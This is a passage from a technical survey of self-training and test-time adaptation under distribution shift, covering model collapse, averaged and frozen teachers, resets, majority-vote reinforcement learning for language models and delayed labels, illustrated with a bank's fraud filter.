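A move of +1.5 is too much for self-training at once, but it could handle three moves of +0.5 with retraining after each. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, gave the first useful bound on the error of this procedure. The model starts with labelled data and then self-trains on unlabelled data from each later period in turn. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers and makes these assumptions:

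- In every period, some linear classifier separates the classes well with a margin of 1/R, where R limits the size of the classifier's weights. It can be a different classifier each time.
- From one period to the next, no input in either class has to move further than ρ to turn the old distribution of that class into the new one, and ρ is smaller than the margin.
- The class shares stay the same, and the inputs are not too large on average.

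They measure the loss on a scale from 0 to 1, counting misclassified inputs as 1 and inputs inside the margin as something in between. After one round of self-training,

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + α* + a sampling term

where α* is the loss of the best classifier for the new period, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. If each shift is half as large as the margin, then ρR = 0.5 and the loss can quadruple. Leaving out the other two terms, a loss of 0.1% could grow to 25.6% in four periods.

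This growth can occur even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Kumar and colleagues constructed data on which the loss at least doubles every two periods until it reaches a half. Gradual self-training can still do better than skipping the intermediate periods. In another of their examples, a model with no errors at the start misclassifies everything two periods later, and self-training directly on the final data does not help. If each class follows a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and the classes move slowly compared with the distance between them, gradual self-training with unlimited data finds the best classifier in every period.

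The theorem implies a trade-off for a bank, because frequent retraining keeps each shift small but each round can multiply the errors of the previous one. Kumar and colleagues also showed that a round of self-training can double the error even when the data have not shifted.

One test of gradual self-training was to classify gender in American high-school yearbook portraits. The source model was trained on 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised the 75% to 77%, while self-training on the 14,000 photographs from the years in between, in chronological order, raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits that gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees, accuracy was 32% without adaptation, 33% with direct self-training and 88% with gradual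 self-training.

Two details of the training were essential. Without regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its labels, accuracy in a separate comparison on the rotating digits fell from 84% to 46%. The theory predicts this drop, because an unregularised model can fit the pseudo-labels perfectly by scaling up its weights, which changes none of its predictions. Replacing hard pseudo-labels with the model's probabilities lowered accuracy from 84% to 44%.

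Kumar and colleagues use "gradual" for the pattern that Cossu and colleagues call incremental. When Kumar's team instead mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits into the upright ones, gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as direct self-training. A bank should therefore not count on self-training when a new fraud tactic slowly replaces an old one, since each fraud is either of the old type or the new.

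### Consistency training and adaptive thresholds

*Consistency training* adds information that the pseudo-labels lack, namely that certain changes to an input do not change its label. FixMatch first makes a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for example by flipping it or shifting it by a few pixels. If the model's confidence on this copy reaches 0.95, its prediction becomes the pseudo-label. The model then learns to predict that label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image:

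L = (1/N) Σ 1[max q(weak(x)) ≥ τ] × (−log q_ŷ(strong(x)))

Training adds this to the usual loss on labelled images. The model is more likely to label the easy copy correctly, and the hard copy gives it something to learn. Sohn and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. The error was 49.8% with plain pseudo-labelling and 5.1% with FixMatch. When they used weak distortion for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. A low threshold increased the error by more than 1.5 points, so a few accurate pseudo-labels were better than many doubtful ones.

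The labelled and unlabelled images in these experiments came from the same source, so there was no distribution shift to overcome. Consistency training also needs alterations that are known to preserve the label. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a bank has more difficulty knowing which changes to a payment are safe. Changing the amount by a few cents or the time by a few minutes should be fine, but a different country might be what makes the payment suspicious.

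A fixed threshold favours the classes that a model learns easily. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, 2021) therefore gives each class its own threshold. It measures how well the model has learned a class by counting the unlabelled inputs that the model assigns to that class with high confidence, and gives classes with low counts lower thresholds (*Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition*, 2023). With four labelled images per class, this cut FixMatch's error by 14% and 19% on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and STL-10 respectively. *FreeMatch* (2022) also replaces the fixed starting threshold, and sets both an overall threshold and one for each class from a moving average of the model's confidence.

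Counting works less well for rare classes such as fraud. The fraud count will always be low, however well the filter recognises fraud, so the method would lower the fraud threshold and let in more false alarms. A related technique, distribution alignment, pushes the class shares of the predictions towards those of the labelled data. It reduced FixMatch's error on CIFAR-100 from about 49% to 40%, but after a label shift it would push the predictions towards the wrong shares.

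### Adapting image models

Rusak and colleagues tested whether self-training could adapt an image classifier to distribution shift without its original training data. Their main test was ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They tuned settings such as the learning rate on four other corruptions. They measured mean corruption error, which divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. They compared entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels and introduced a pseudo-label loss that limits the influence of any single wrong label.

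For ResNet50, a standard network, the score fell from 76.7 to 50.5 with the robust loss and to 51.6 with entropy minimisation. Recomputing the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its internal signals lowered the score to 62.2 on its own, so more than half of the improvement did not require pseudo-labels. On the four corruptions used for tuning, adjusting only the 5,300 parameters that rescale these signals worked better than adjusting all 22.6 million. Self-training also lowered the score of a much larger network, which had already been trained on 300 million extra images, from 28.3 to 22.0.

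Self-training failed where its assumptions did not hold. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet50 misclassifies, so ResNet50 starts at 0% accuracy, and self-training raised this only to 0.13%, about the level of guessing. On simple line drawings, where the error was already 98% or more, self-training increased it for all three networks tested. On infographics, it helped two networks but raised the largest network's error from 78% to 94%. Self-training worked on tissue images from a new hospital but not on two data sets that mixed many kinds of shift. After too many passes over the data, the models collapsed.

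Even successful adaptation distorted the models' confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.3 to 10.6 points, and to 18.7 for the most severe corruptions. This matters to a bank that blocks payments above a certain probability of fraud or corrects its scores for a new fraud rate, because both practices need calibrated probabilities.

More recent work adapts vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images and classify a new image by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a cat". An early method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes 64 altered copies of each image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the text's numerical representation to lower the entropy of the average prediction over these copies, and discards the adjustment before the next image.

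Progress since then has been slower than one might expect from the number of papers. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 methods under identical conditions. On ten data sets that require fine distinctions, such as between car models or flower species, one version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation, 57.8% with TPT and 59.4% with the best later method. On a similar model, SigLIP, TPT raised accuracy on these data sets by 0.2 points and the six other methods tested lowered it, though some raised accuracy by several points on variants of ImageNet. The study also found that the methods that raised accuracy often made the models less trustworthy on measures such as calibration.

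In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods to see where the gains come from. Running TPT for 20 training steps instead of one raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Filtering out low-confidence copies of the image added about 3 points by itself. Another method skips training and takes a vote among the predictions for the confident copies. On four natural variants of ImageNet it averaged 60.9%, against 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% for unadapted CLIP. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from making predictions on several versions of an image, not from changing the model.

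The best method depended on the shift. On the natural variants, adjusting a small set of numbers for each class worked best, with 63.0% accuracy. On fine distinctions, a method that only keeps running statistics of past predictions was best, with 69.4% against 63.8% for unadapted CLIP. On corrupted images, a form of entropy minimisation that adjusts the normalisation layers raised accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0%. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's adjustments accumulate from image to image, accuracy fell to about 3%. This instability is hard to avoid on long streams of data.

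### Language models that vote on their own answers

A language model can produce pseudo-labels by answering the same question many times. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model writes 64 solutions to a problem and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions then makes the model more likely to write solutions that earn the reward.

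Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved its accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on those same problems without their answers. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, the method did nearly as well as training with the true answers. But on graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The gains also shrank as problems became harder, with a smaller model improving by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest.

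At the start of training on the AIME problems, only 37% of the voted answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose 11 of 64 solutions agree on a wrong answer, 3 are correct, and the other 50 give scattered wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer, but those 50 solutions correctly receive no reward, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

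This figure looks better than it should, however, because in the example every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and the 3 correct solutions receive none. *TRUER* (2026) found this pattern in practice. Rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training on MATH-500, and further training did not consistently make the rewards more accurate.

Taking more votes does not solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. If each solution is right with probability ½ + γ, the chance that the majority of m solutions is wrong is at most exp(−2mγ²). If the probability is ½ − γ, the same bound applies to the chance that the majority is right. With 65 solutions, a model that is right 60% of the time wins the vote about 95% of the time, and one that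 is right 40% of the time loses it about as often. Either model can produce a lopsided vote, so the model's own samples cannot generally show which case applies.

Training then reinforces the error. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) describe how a wrong answer that wins the vote is rewarded, becomes more common in the next batch of solutions, and wins the next vote by a larger margin.

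Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage by following individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve another 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. This did not show in overall accuracy, because the models became more consistent on problems they already solved some of the time. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems while its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Among the problems it ended up failing, the correct answer had won about 58% of votes early on and almost none by the last third of training.

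Zuo and colleagues are more optimistic. In one of their runs, the model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than majority voting had achieved before training, so the model did more than copy its first set of votes. Both findings could hold if most of the gain came from problems where the correct answer was already common but not yet the most common.

Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no labels. The *flip rate*, the share of problems whose voted answer changes from one step to the next, rises early in training and drops before accuracy does. Their remedy reduces the reward while votes are unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips many updates on problems where an answer that was once contested now dominates. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%.

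Other remedies change how the votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accepts only strong majorities, and on uncertain questions trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) also weighs how similar the solutions' reasoning is and how confident the model was. It improved accuracy by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for plain voting. Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 tests, but it cannot correct a large majority that is wrong. As *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out, most of these methods still depend on how often the model gives an answer.

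Liao and colleagues weight the vote by running code. A second language model turns each solution into a short program, runs it, and checks whether the result matches the solution's answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. For a small mathematics model, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8%. The check works because arithmetic does not depend on the model's predictions, but it can be used only for questions whose answers a program can test.

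## Keeping repeated self-training stable

If a bank self-trains its fraud filter every night, the filter goes through 365 rounds a year. With test-time adaptation, the filter predicts labels for each batch of incoming payments and then updates itself on the same payments. At a million payments a day and 64 per batch, it would update itself more than 15,000 times a day, so errors too small to matter in one round can build up.

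### Updating a model on a stream

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) describes three ways a method can receive unlabelled data. It may have the whole data set and go through it several times. It may adapt to a single batch and then discard the changes, as test-time prompt tuning does. Or it may receive a stream, processing each batch once and carrying its changes over to the next. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual constraints for streams: the method has no access to the original training data, usually makes one update per batch, and receives no signal when the distribution changes.

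Methods differ in how much of the model they change. The mildest option, which Rusak and colleagues also tested, uses the current batch to recompute the averages and standard deviations that normalise the network's internal signals. It uses no pseudo-labels and carries nothing over to the next batch, so errors cannot accumulate. Other methods also train the scale and shift parameters that follow each normalisation, and some train every weight in the network.

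Tent (2021) recomputes the normalisation statistics on each batch and trains the scale and shift parameters to minimise the entropy of the predictions. Many later methods build on it, but its accuracy declined on long streams. CoTTA (2022) was an early attempt to prevent this decline. It takes its pseudo-labels from a second, slowly changing copy of the model, and when the source model is unsure about an image, it averages the predictions over 32 altered versions of the image. At each step it also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values.

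### How a model collapses

Suppose a traffic camera's images become foggy and the network starts to mistake some vans for buses, with 60% confidence. Minimising entropy raises that confidence by changing parameters that the network uses for every image, so the network mistakes a few more vans for buses in the next batch. It then trains on those mistakes as well. Without true labels, nothing corrects the bias towards "bus", and each update makes the next mistake more likely.

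The model may eventually predict only a few classes for all inputs, which is called *model collapse*. Entropy minimisation cannot get the model out of this state, because a model that calls every image a bus with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tracked ten randomly chosen classes in the predictions of ETA, a variant of Tent, on a stream where all classes were equally common. ETA predicted a wide range of classes at first, but the range then shrank abruptly, and eventually the model never predicted any of the ten.

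Collapse can take longer to appear than the usual tests last. One standard test joins the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C into a stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (*RDumb*, 2023) built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark ten times as long. Each image has two corruptions, such as noise and blur, and one grows stronger as the other fades as the stream proceeds. They adjusted the strengths to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet50 constant along each stream, at about 34%, 17% or 2% for the easy, medium and hard versions.

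The table gives their average accuracies on the shorter stream and on the medium version of CCC. ETA skips images that the model is uncertain about or whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA does the same and also penalizes moving the weights away from their original values. RDumb periodically resets the weights to those values.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
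| Source model, no adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA was more accurate than every earlier method on the shorter stream but less accurate than Tent on the longer one. CoTTA also fell below the source model, despite its safeguards. Press and colleagues call any model less accurate than its source "collapsed", so the term covers more than models that predict only a few classes. By this definition, EATA did not collapse with ResNet50, but with a vision transformer its accuracy on the medium version was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

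### Why an averaged teacher drifts

CoTTA's second copy of the model is an *averaged teacher*. The student trains on each batch, and the teacher provides the pseudo-labels. Both begin with the source model's weights. After step n, the method moves the teacher's weights T slightly towards the student's weights S:

T_n = β T_{n−1} + (1 − β) S_n

The factor β is usually 0.999, so one bad update to the student changes the teacher by only a thousandth as much. This keeps the pseudo-labels steady from one batch to the next. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

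T_n = βⁿ T_0 + (1 − β) Σ_{i=1}^{n} β^{n−i} S_i

where T_0 is the source model. Its weight in the teacher is βⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The rest of the teacher is an average of past students, mostly from the last few thousand steps. If the student drifts steadily in the wrong direction, the teacher follows about 1,000 steps behind.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, use this formula to explain why averaging only postpones the accumulation of errors. They split each change to the student into the step that true labels would have produced and an error due to wrong pseudo-labels. As the teacher absorbs these errors, its pseudo-labels get worse, which makes the student's next errors larger. Common tests end too early to show this. One widely used ImageNet-C stream has 5,000 images per corruption,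 or about 1,170 batches of 64 across all corruptions, and the source model still makes up 31% of the teacher at the end.

Sójka and colleagues disagree with the view, which they attribute to the survey by Maharana and colleagues, that using a teacher and student inherently prevents collapse. They tested it on ImageNet-C by comparing an averaged teacher with one frozen at the source model's weights (β = 1). To isolate the teacher's effect, they left out other safeguards, such as randomly restoring weights. The student, a ResNet50, trained to match the teacher's predictions on altered versions of the images.

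After one pass through the stream, accuracy was similar with the averaged teacher (27.3%) and the frozen teacher (28.8%). When Sójka and colleagues repeated the stream 20 times, average accuracy was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, compared with 18.0% for the source model. On CCC, accuracy was 1.6% with the averaged teacher, 27.2% with the frozen one and 16.8% for the source model. They also tried a contrastive loss, which makes the network's internal representations of two altered versions of an image more alike. On the repeated stream, this reached 22.1% with the averaged teacher and 36.9% with the frozen one.

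Both networks also recomputed their normalisation statistics for every batch, and in a separate test with batches of 64 this alone gave 31.4% on the same stream. The 31.3% therefore does not show that the student learned anything useful from the frozen teacher. The contrastive loss did add about 5 points to that. Sójka and colleagues also compared training with a frozen teacher against recomputing the statistics, using four complete methods on four data sets at two batch sizes. Training with the frozen teacher did at least as well in 26 of the 32 cases.

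Freezing the teacher prevented most failures in these complete methods. On long streams, accuracy fell at least one point below the source model's in 21 of 40 tests with averaged teachers and in three with frozen teachers. Those three tests all used batches of only ten images.

### The cost of freezing the teacher

A frozen teacher's pseudo-labels cannot improve as the student adapts. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, the full version of CoTTA had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, 52.8%, and freezing its teacher reduced this to 35.4%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes, freezing the teacher reduced accuracy from 50.5% to 39.5%. The version with the frozen teacher was still more accurate than the source model on both datasets.

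A compromise is to let the teacher change for a while and then freeze it. When Sójka and colleagues froze CoTTA's teacher after the first pass, its accuracy on the ImageNet-C stream was 45.0%. But the right time to freeze depends on the data. On DomainNet, which contains images in different styles, this approach reached 49.1%, compared with 56.0% for freezing the teacher from the start.

CoTTA's advantage on ImageNet-C might also disappear on a longer stream. The share of images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model misclassified rose with each pass. In another test, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Sójka and colleagues slowed the updates to CoTTA's teacher by setting β to 0.9999. Over 20 passes, CoTTA averaged 78.3% accuracy, against 68.4% with a frozen teacher. When they extended the stream to 100 passes, its accuracy fell well below that of the frozen teacher.

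### Resetting the model

Press and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, RDumb, which adapts the model with ETA's loss and restores the source model after every 1,000 updates. They chose this interval using four kinds of corruption that they kept out of the main test. RDumb matched or beat the earlier methods on every benchmark they used.

MEMO, a 2021 method, returns to the source model after every image, the most frequent reset possible, so it cannot accumulate errors. It works much like test-time prompt tuning but changes the model's own weights. In a test by Sójka and colleagues, it took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small images, compared with 3 seconds for the source model and 25 to 41 seconds for the methods with a teacher.

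A fixed schedule can reset a model that is working well. Lim and colleagues measured RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard version of CCC. About 40% of resets reduced accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points. The model then needed 214 batches on average to recover, more than a fifth of the time until the next reset.

Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when the model's predictions concentrate on too few classes. For each batch, their method averages the model's raw scores for each class and converts the averages into probabilities p_c. The concentration is

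C_t = Σ_c p_c log p_c

This is the negative of the entropy. With 1,000 classes, C_t is −6.9 if all classes are equally likely, −2.3 if the predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, and 0 if they all fall in one. The method compares C_t with a running average of its past values:

A_t = μ A_{t−1} + (1 − μ) C_t

It resets the model whenever C_t > A_{t−1}. The average starts at a high value, giving the model some time to adapt, and returns to that value after each reset.

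The reset restores only part of the network. Earlier research on wrong labels had found that the damage begins in the layers nearest the output, so the method restores those first. The share of layers it restores is

r_t = r_0 + λ (C_t − A_{t−1})

up to a maximum of 100%, where r_0 is the smallest share and λ controls how quickly the share grows. In a network with 15 layers, r_t = 0.5 restores the last eight. The method also pulls parameters that mattered for earlier data towards their past average values, to recover some of what a reset erases. When the adapted model often disagrees with the source model, the pull becomes stronger.

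The main tests added resets to ROID, a method that continually mixes some of the source model's weights into the adapted model. On the hard version of CCC, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with RDumb's fixed schedule and 22.2% with the new method. The source model reached 1.3%. On the medium version, the fixed schedule lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 40.5% to 40.1%, while the new method raised it to 42.8%. Both the timing and the partial resets contributed to the gain. In a smaller comparison across all three difficulty levels, the full method averaged 38.3%, compared with 35.9% with resets at fixed intervals and 35.4% when every reset restored the whole network.

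Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small held-out part of the hard version of CCC, the benchmark on which their method gained most. The same settings also gave the best results on their three other benchmarks, though by smaller margins. When they randomly varied how long each corruption lasted, resetting at fixed intervals lowered ROID's accuracy on a hard stream from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their method raised it to 21.6%.

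### When the source model is wrong

Resets, frozen teachers and penalties for leaving the original weights all rely on the source model. On the hard version of CCC, the source ResNet50 classifies only about 1% of images correctly. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes weakening the penalty that pulls the model towards the source when the source model's predictions are uncertain. It multiplies the penalty by 1 − H, where H is the entropy of those predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the hard version of CCC, H was about 0.74, so the penalty was only about a quarter of its usual strength. The complete method reduced the average error by 1.05 points compared with ROID and Lim's resets, but only about 0.04 points of this came from weakening the penalty.

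The same paper found that resets can lower accuracy. With a vision transformer on the hard version of CCC, ROID was 24.0% accurate without resets, 23.5% with RDumb's schedule and 16.0% with Lim's method. Lim and colleagues had found the opposite order on the same kind of network and benchmark, with 14.3%, 25.7% and 28.1% respectively. Stream length probably explains much of the difference. The later paper used 50,000 images per stream, less than 1% of the original 7.5 million, so the model without resets had little time to accumulate errors, while the others still lost what they had learned at each reset.

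Entropy can detect a source model's uncertainty but not its confident mistakes. In the gift-card scam, each reset would restore the original filter's confident mistake, and a frozen teacher would keep supplying that mistake as a label. The benchmarks do not test such a case, because corrupting a photograph does not change its label. Maharana and colleagues also limit their survey to covariate shift.

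### A stream without collapse

Repeated adaptation does not always end in collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, adapted a network to 256 consecutive batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images without resetting it. The stream went through six corruptions, two of which came back later. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second. EATA and the method that only recomputes normalisation statistics were each as accurate on these images the second time as the first.

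These results are consistent with those on long streams, because 256 batches are too few to show the failures that Sójka and colleagues observed. They also ran Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a similar network and the same learning rate. Over one pass of about 2,300 batches of 64, Tent's accuracy averaged 77.8%, compared with 56.5% for the source model. Over 20 passes, it averaged 20.1%.

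The choice of tested methods also matters. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test an averaged teacher, which would still have been 77% source model after 256 steps. Recomputing statistics for each batch cannot lead to collapse on a stream of any length. In their main experiment, EATA's accuracy differed from that of per-batch recomputation by only 0.09 points on average, which suggests that EATA's filter rejected most of the images it could have learned from. Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their conclusion to streams of the length they tested.

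In the main experiment, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, starting with a fresh model for each. It lowered accuracy in six combinations, all with mild corruptions on which the source model was already about 90% accurate or better. The largest reported loss was 1.1 points, on slightly brightened images. A bank that adapts its filter continually would therefore risk losing some accuracy even in months when the payments had hardly changed.

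### Small batches and skewed classes

Small batches make the normalisation statistics noisier and increase the number of updates for the same number of inputs. When Sójka and colleagues reduced the batch size from 64 to 10 on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, the accuracy of a model that only recomputed these statistics fell from 31.4% to 26.9%. CoTTA's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 3.8%, even though they had lowered its learning rate in proportion. If inputs arrive one at a time, a system can store them and update once it has enough, as Lim and colleagues suggest, but this delays adaptation.

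The order of the inputs can cause similar problems. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where consecutive camera frames show mostly the same kinds of object. If every image in a batch shows a pedestrian, subtracting the batch average removes part of the signal pedestrians share. Minimising entropy on such a batch also pushes the model towards predicting pedestrians everywhere. Sójka and colleagues found that frozen teachers helped more as the images became more sorted by class, but accuracy still fell.

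If a method detects collapse by looking for concentrated predictions, a class-skewed batch might trigger a false alarm. Lim and colleagues argue that their running average adjusts to consistently skewed predictions. When they strongly skewed the class order of an ImageNet-C stream, their method's accuracy fell only from 49.5% to 49.1%. They also argue that resetting after an unusually skewed batch is useful even if the model is healthy, because such a batch produces a biased update. In one experiment, lowering the reset threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy.

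Collapse is harder for this detector to spot in fraud detection than in image classification. With two classes, C_t lies between −0.69 and 0. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and the fraud filter's averaged prediction matches this rate, C_t is −0.014. A collapsed filter that approves everything has a C_t of 0, so collapse would change C_t by only 0.014, which normal variation in the payments could easily hide.

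### Settings that need labels to tune

Every method here has settings that affect its stability, such as the learning rate, the teacher's β or the interval between resets. Raising the learning rate to ten times its usual value cut CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated CIFAR-10 stream from 56.0% to 10.3%, about the level of guessing. With a frozen teacher, the same change cut accuracy from 68.3% to 51.9%, also worse than the source model. Sójka and colleagues found frozen teachers less sensitive to the learning rate overall, but a bad choice could still reduce their accuracy.

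Choosing these settings is hard without labels, as is deciding when to stop training. Sójka and colleagues used labels to tune CoTTA's learning rate on the long ImageNet-C stream, then used that rate on this stream and three other data sets. Average accuracy over the four was 40.0%, compared with 51.2% at the default settings and 59.5% with separate tuning on the true labels of each data set. The best β also varied, from 0.9995 on ImageNet-C to 0.9999 on CIFAR-10.

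The length of the stream also matters. CoTTA's slowed teacher did better than a frozen one over 20 passes but worse over 100. A bank does not know in advance how long its filter will run before payments change in a way that requires full retraining. It could test settings on old labelled payments, in their original order, to see which would have been stable on past shifts, but it will learn whether a setting suits the current shift only when disputes supply true labels.

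## Training on true labels that arrive late

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank gets a label that its fraud filter did not produce. Training on disputes therefore avoids the self-reinforcing errors of self-training. But disputes arrive weeks or months after the payments, so the newest labels describe fraud as it was then.

### Fixed, random and unending delay

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between labels that arrive immediately, after a constant or random delay, or never. It lists six problems for classifiers on data streams, of which researchers had addressed label delay the least.

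The delay is fixed when the outcome becomes known at a set time. A forecast of electricity demand at noon tomorrow gets its label at noon tomorrow. A lender that defines default as a missed payment within the first year can label every loan after twelve months.

More often the delay is random. A cardholder may notice a strange payment the same evening or only on a statement a month later. After an operation, doctors may need weeks of follow-up to tell recovery from complications. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) reports that developers discovered defects between one day and more than 11 years after the change that caused them, though the median was typically 90 days or less. Waiting 11 years for a label is impractical, so a team may treat a change as clean if no defect has turned up after 90 days, which mislabels changes whose defects are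 found later.

In the worst case, labels for new data never arrive, a condition researchers call extreme verification latency. *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (2023) describes the usual setting, in which the learner has labels only at the start of the stream. For example, engineers might label a machine's sensor readings during installation and never inspect the machine again.

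### What the bank knows at time t

Suppose each label arrives exactly d payments after its input. When payment t arrives, the bank has

- labelled payments (x_1, y_1), …, (x_{t−d}, y_{t−d})
- bare inputs x_{t−d+1}, …, x_t

If a system processes a million payments a day and labels arrive after 90 days, 90 million payments have no labels yet. If the delay is random, labeled and unlabeled payments overlap in time, because some of yesterday's payments already have labels and some of last month's do not.

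The simplest procedure keeps the waiting payments in a queue and trains the filter on each one when its label arrives. The filter then fits the distribution P_{t−d}(x, y) but has to predict labels for payments from P_t(x, y), so the procedure assumes that the two are close. Under pure covariate or label shift, the bank can relax this assumption by using the inputs of the waiting payments to re-weight the labelled ones. But a concept shift that began after payment t − d has not affected any label that has arrived, and it may not show in the inputs.

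### The delay-to-drift ratio

Whether a delay is long depends on how fast the data change. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, therefore measure it with the *delay-to-drift ratio*

ρ = d / W

where W is the number of payments over which the distribution changes. Suppose that fraudsters switch from electronics to gift cards over W = 10,000 payments, and that the share of frauds using gift cards rises steadily from 0% at payment 0 to 100% at payment 10,000. The table shows what the bank's newest labels reveal at the three delays that Awad and Sengar tested.

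| Delay d | Ratio ρ | First label from the shift arrives | Gift-card share in the newest labels at payment 10,000 | Newest labels match current fraud again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.25 | after payment 2,500 | 75% | from payment 12,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | after payment 10,000 | 0% | from payment 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | after payment 20,000 | 0% | from payment 30,000 |

At a ratio of 0.25, the newest labels are at most 25 percentage points behind. At a ratio of 1, they still contain only electronics fraud when gift cards first account for all current fraud. At a ratio of 2, this complete mismatch lasts for another 10,000 payments. Awad and Sengar call the three cases safe, boundary and unsafe.

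The ratio determines how bad the mismatch gets, but not how much of it there is in total. Let s(t) be the gift-card share of current fraud, so that the newest labels have a share of s(t − d). The sum of the gaps over the whole shift is

Σ_t [s(t) − s(t − d)] = d

for any W. A slower shift spreads the same mismatch over more payments. If the filter's extra errors are proportional to the gap, one complete shift costs about the same number of errors whether it happens overnight or over a month.

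A filter trained on all its labelled history is more out of date than its newest labels, because older examples outnumber them. The bank also needs to know how long a fraud tactic takes to spread (W) to calculate ρ, the label delay divided by W. If labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive and a tactic takes 60 days to spread, ρ is between 0.5 and 3, but the bank can measure those 60 days only after the labels arrive.

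### How much accuracy the delay costs

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Parreira and Prati (2026) compared seven levels of label delay on eleven data sets and found that predictive performance fell as the delay grew.

Awad and Sengar asked when the loss is large and whether a classifier can recover it. They generated six synthetic streams of 100,000 examples, each with one concept shift in the middle. The shift was either instantaneous or spread over 10,000 examples, and the rare class made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the stream. They tested 15 classifiers, nine of which compensate for the rare class by resampling its examples or creating artificial ones. They scored each classifier by its G-mean, the square root of the product of its recalls on the two classes. Recall is the share of a class that the classifier identifies, so a filter that approves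 everything has a G-mean of zero.

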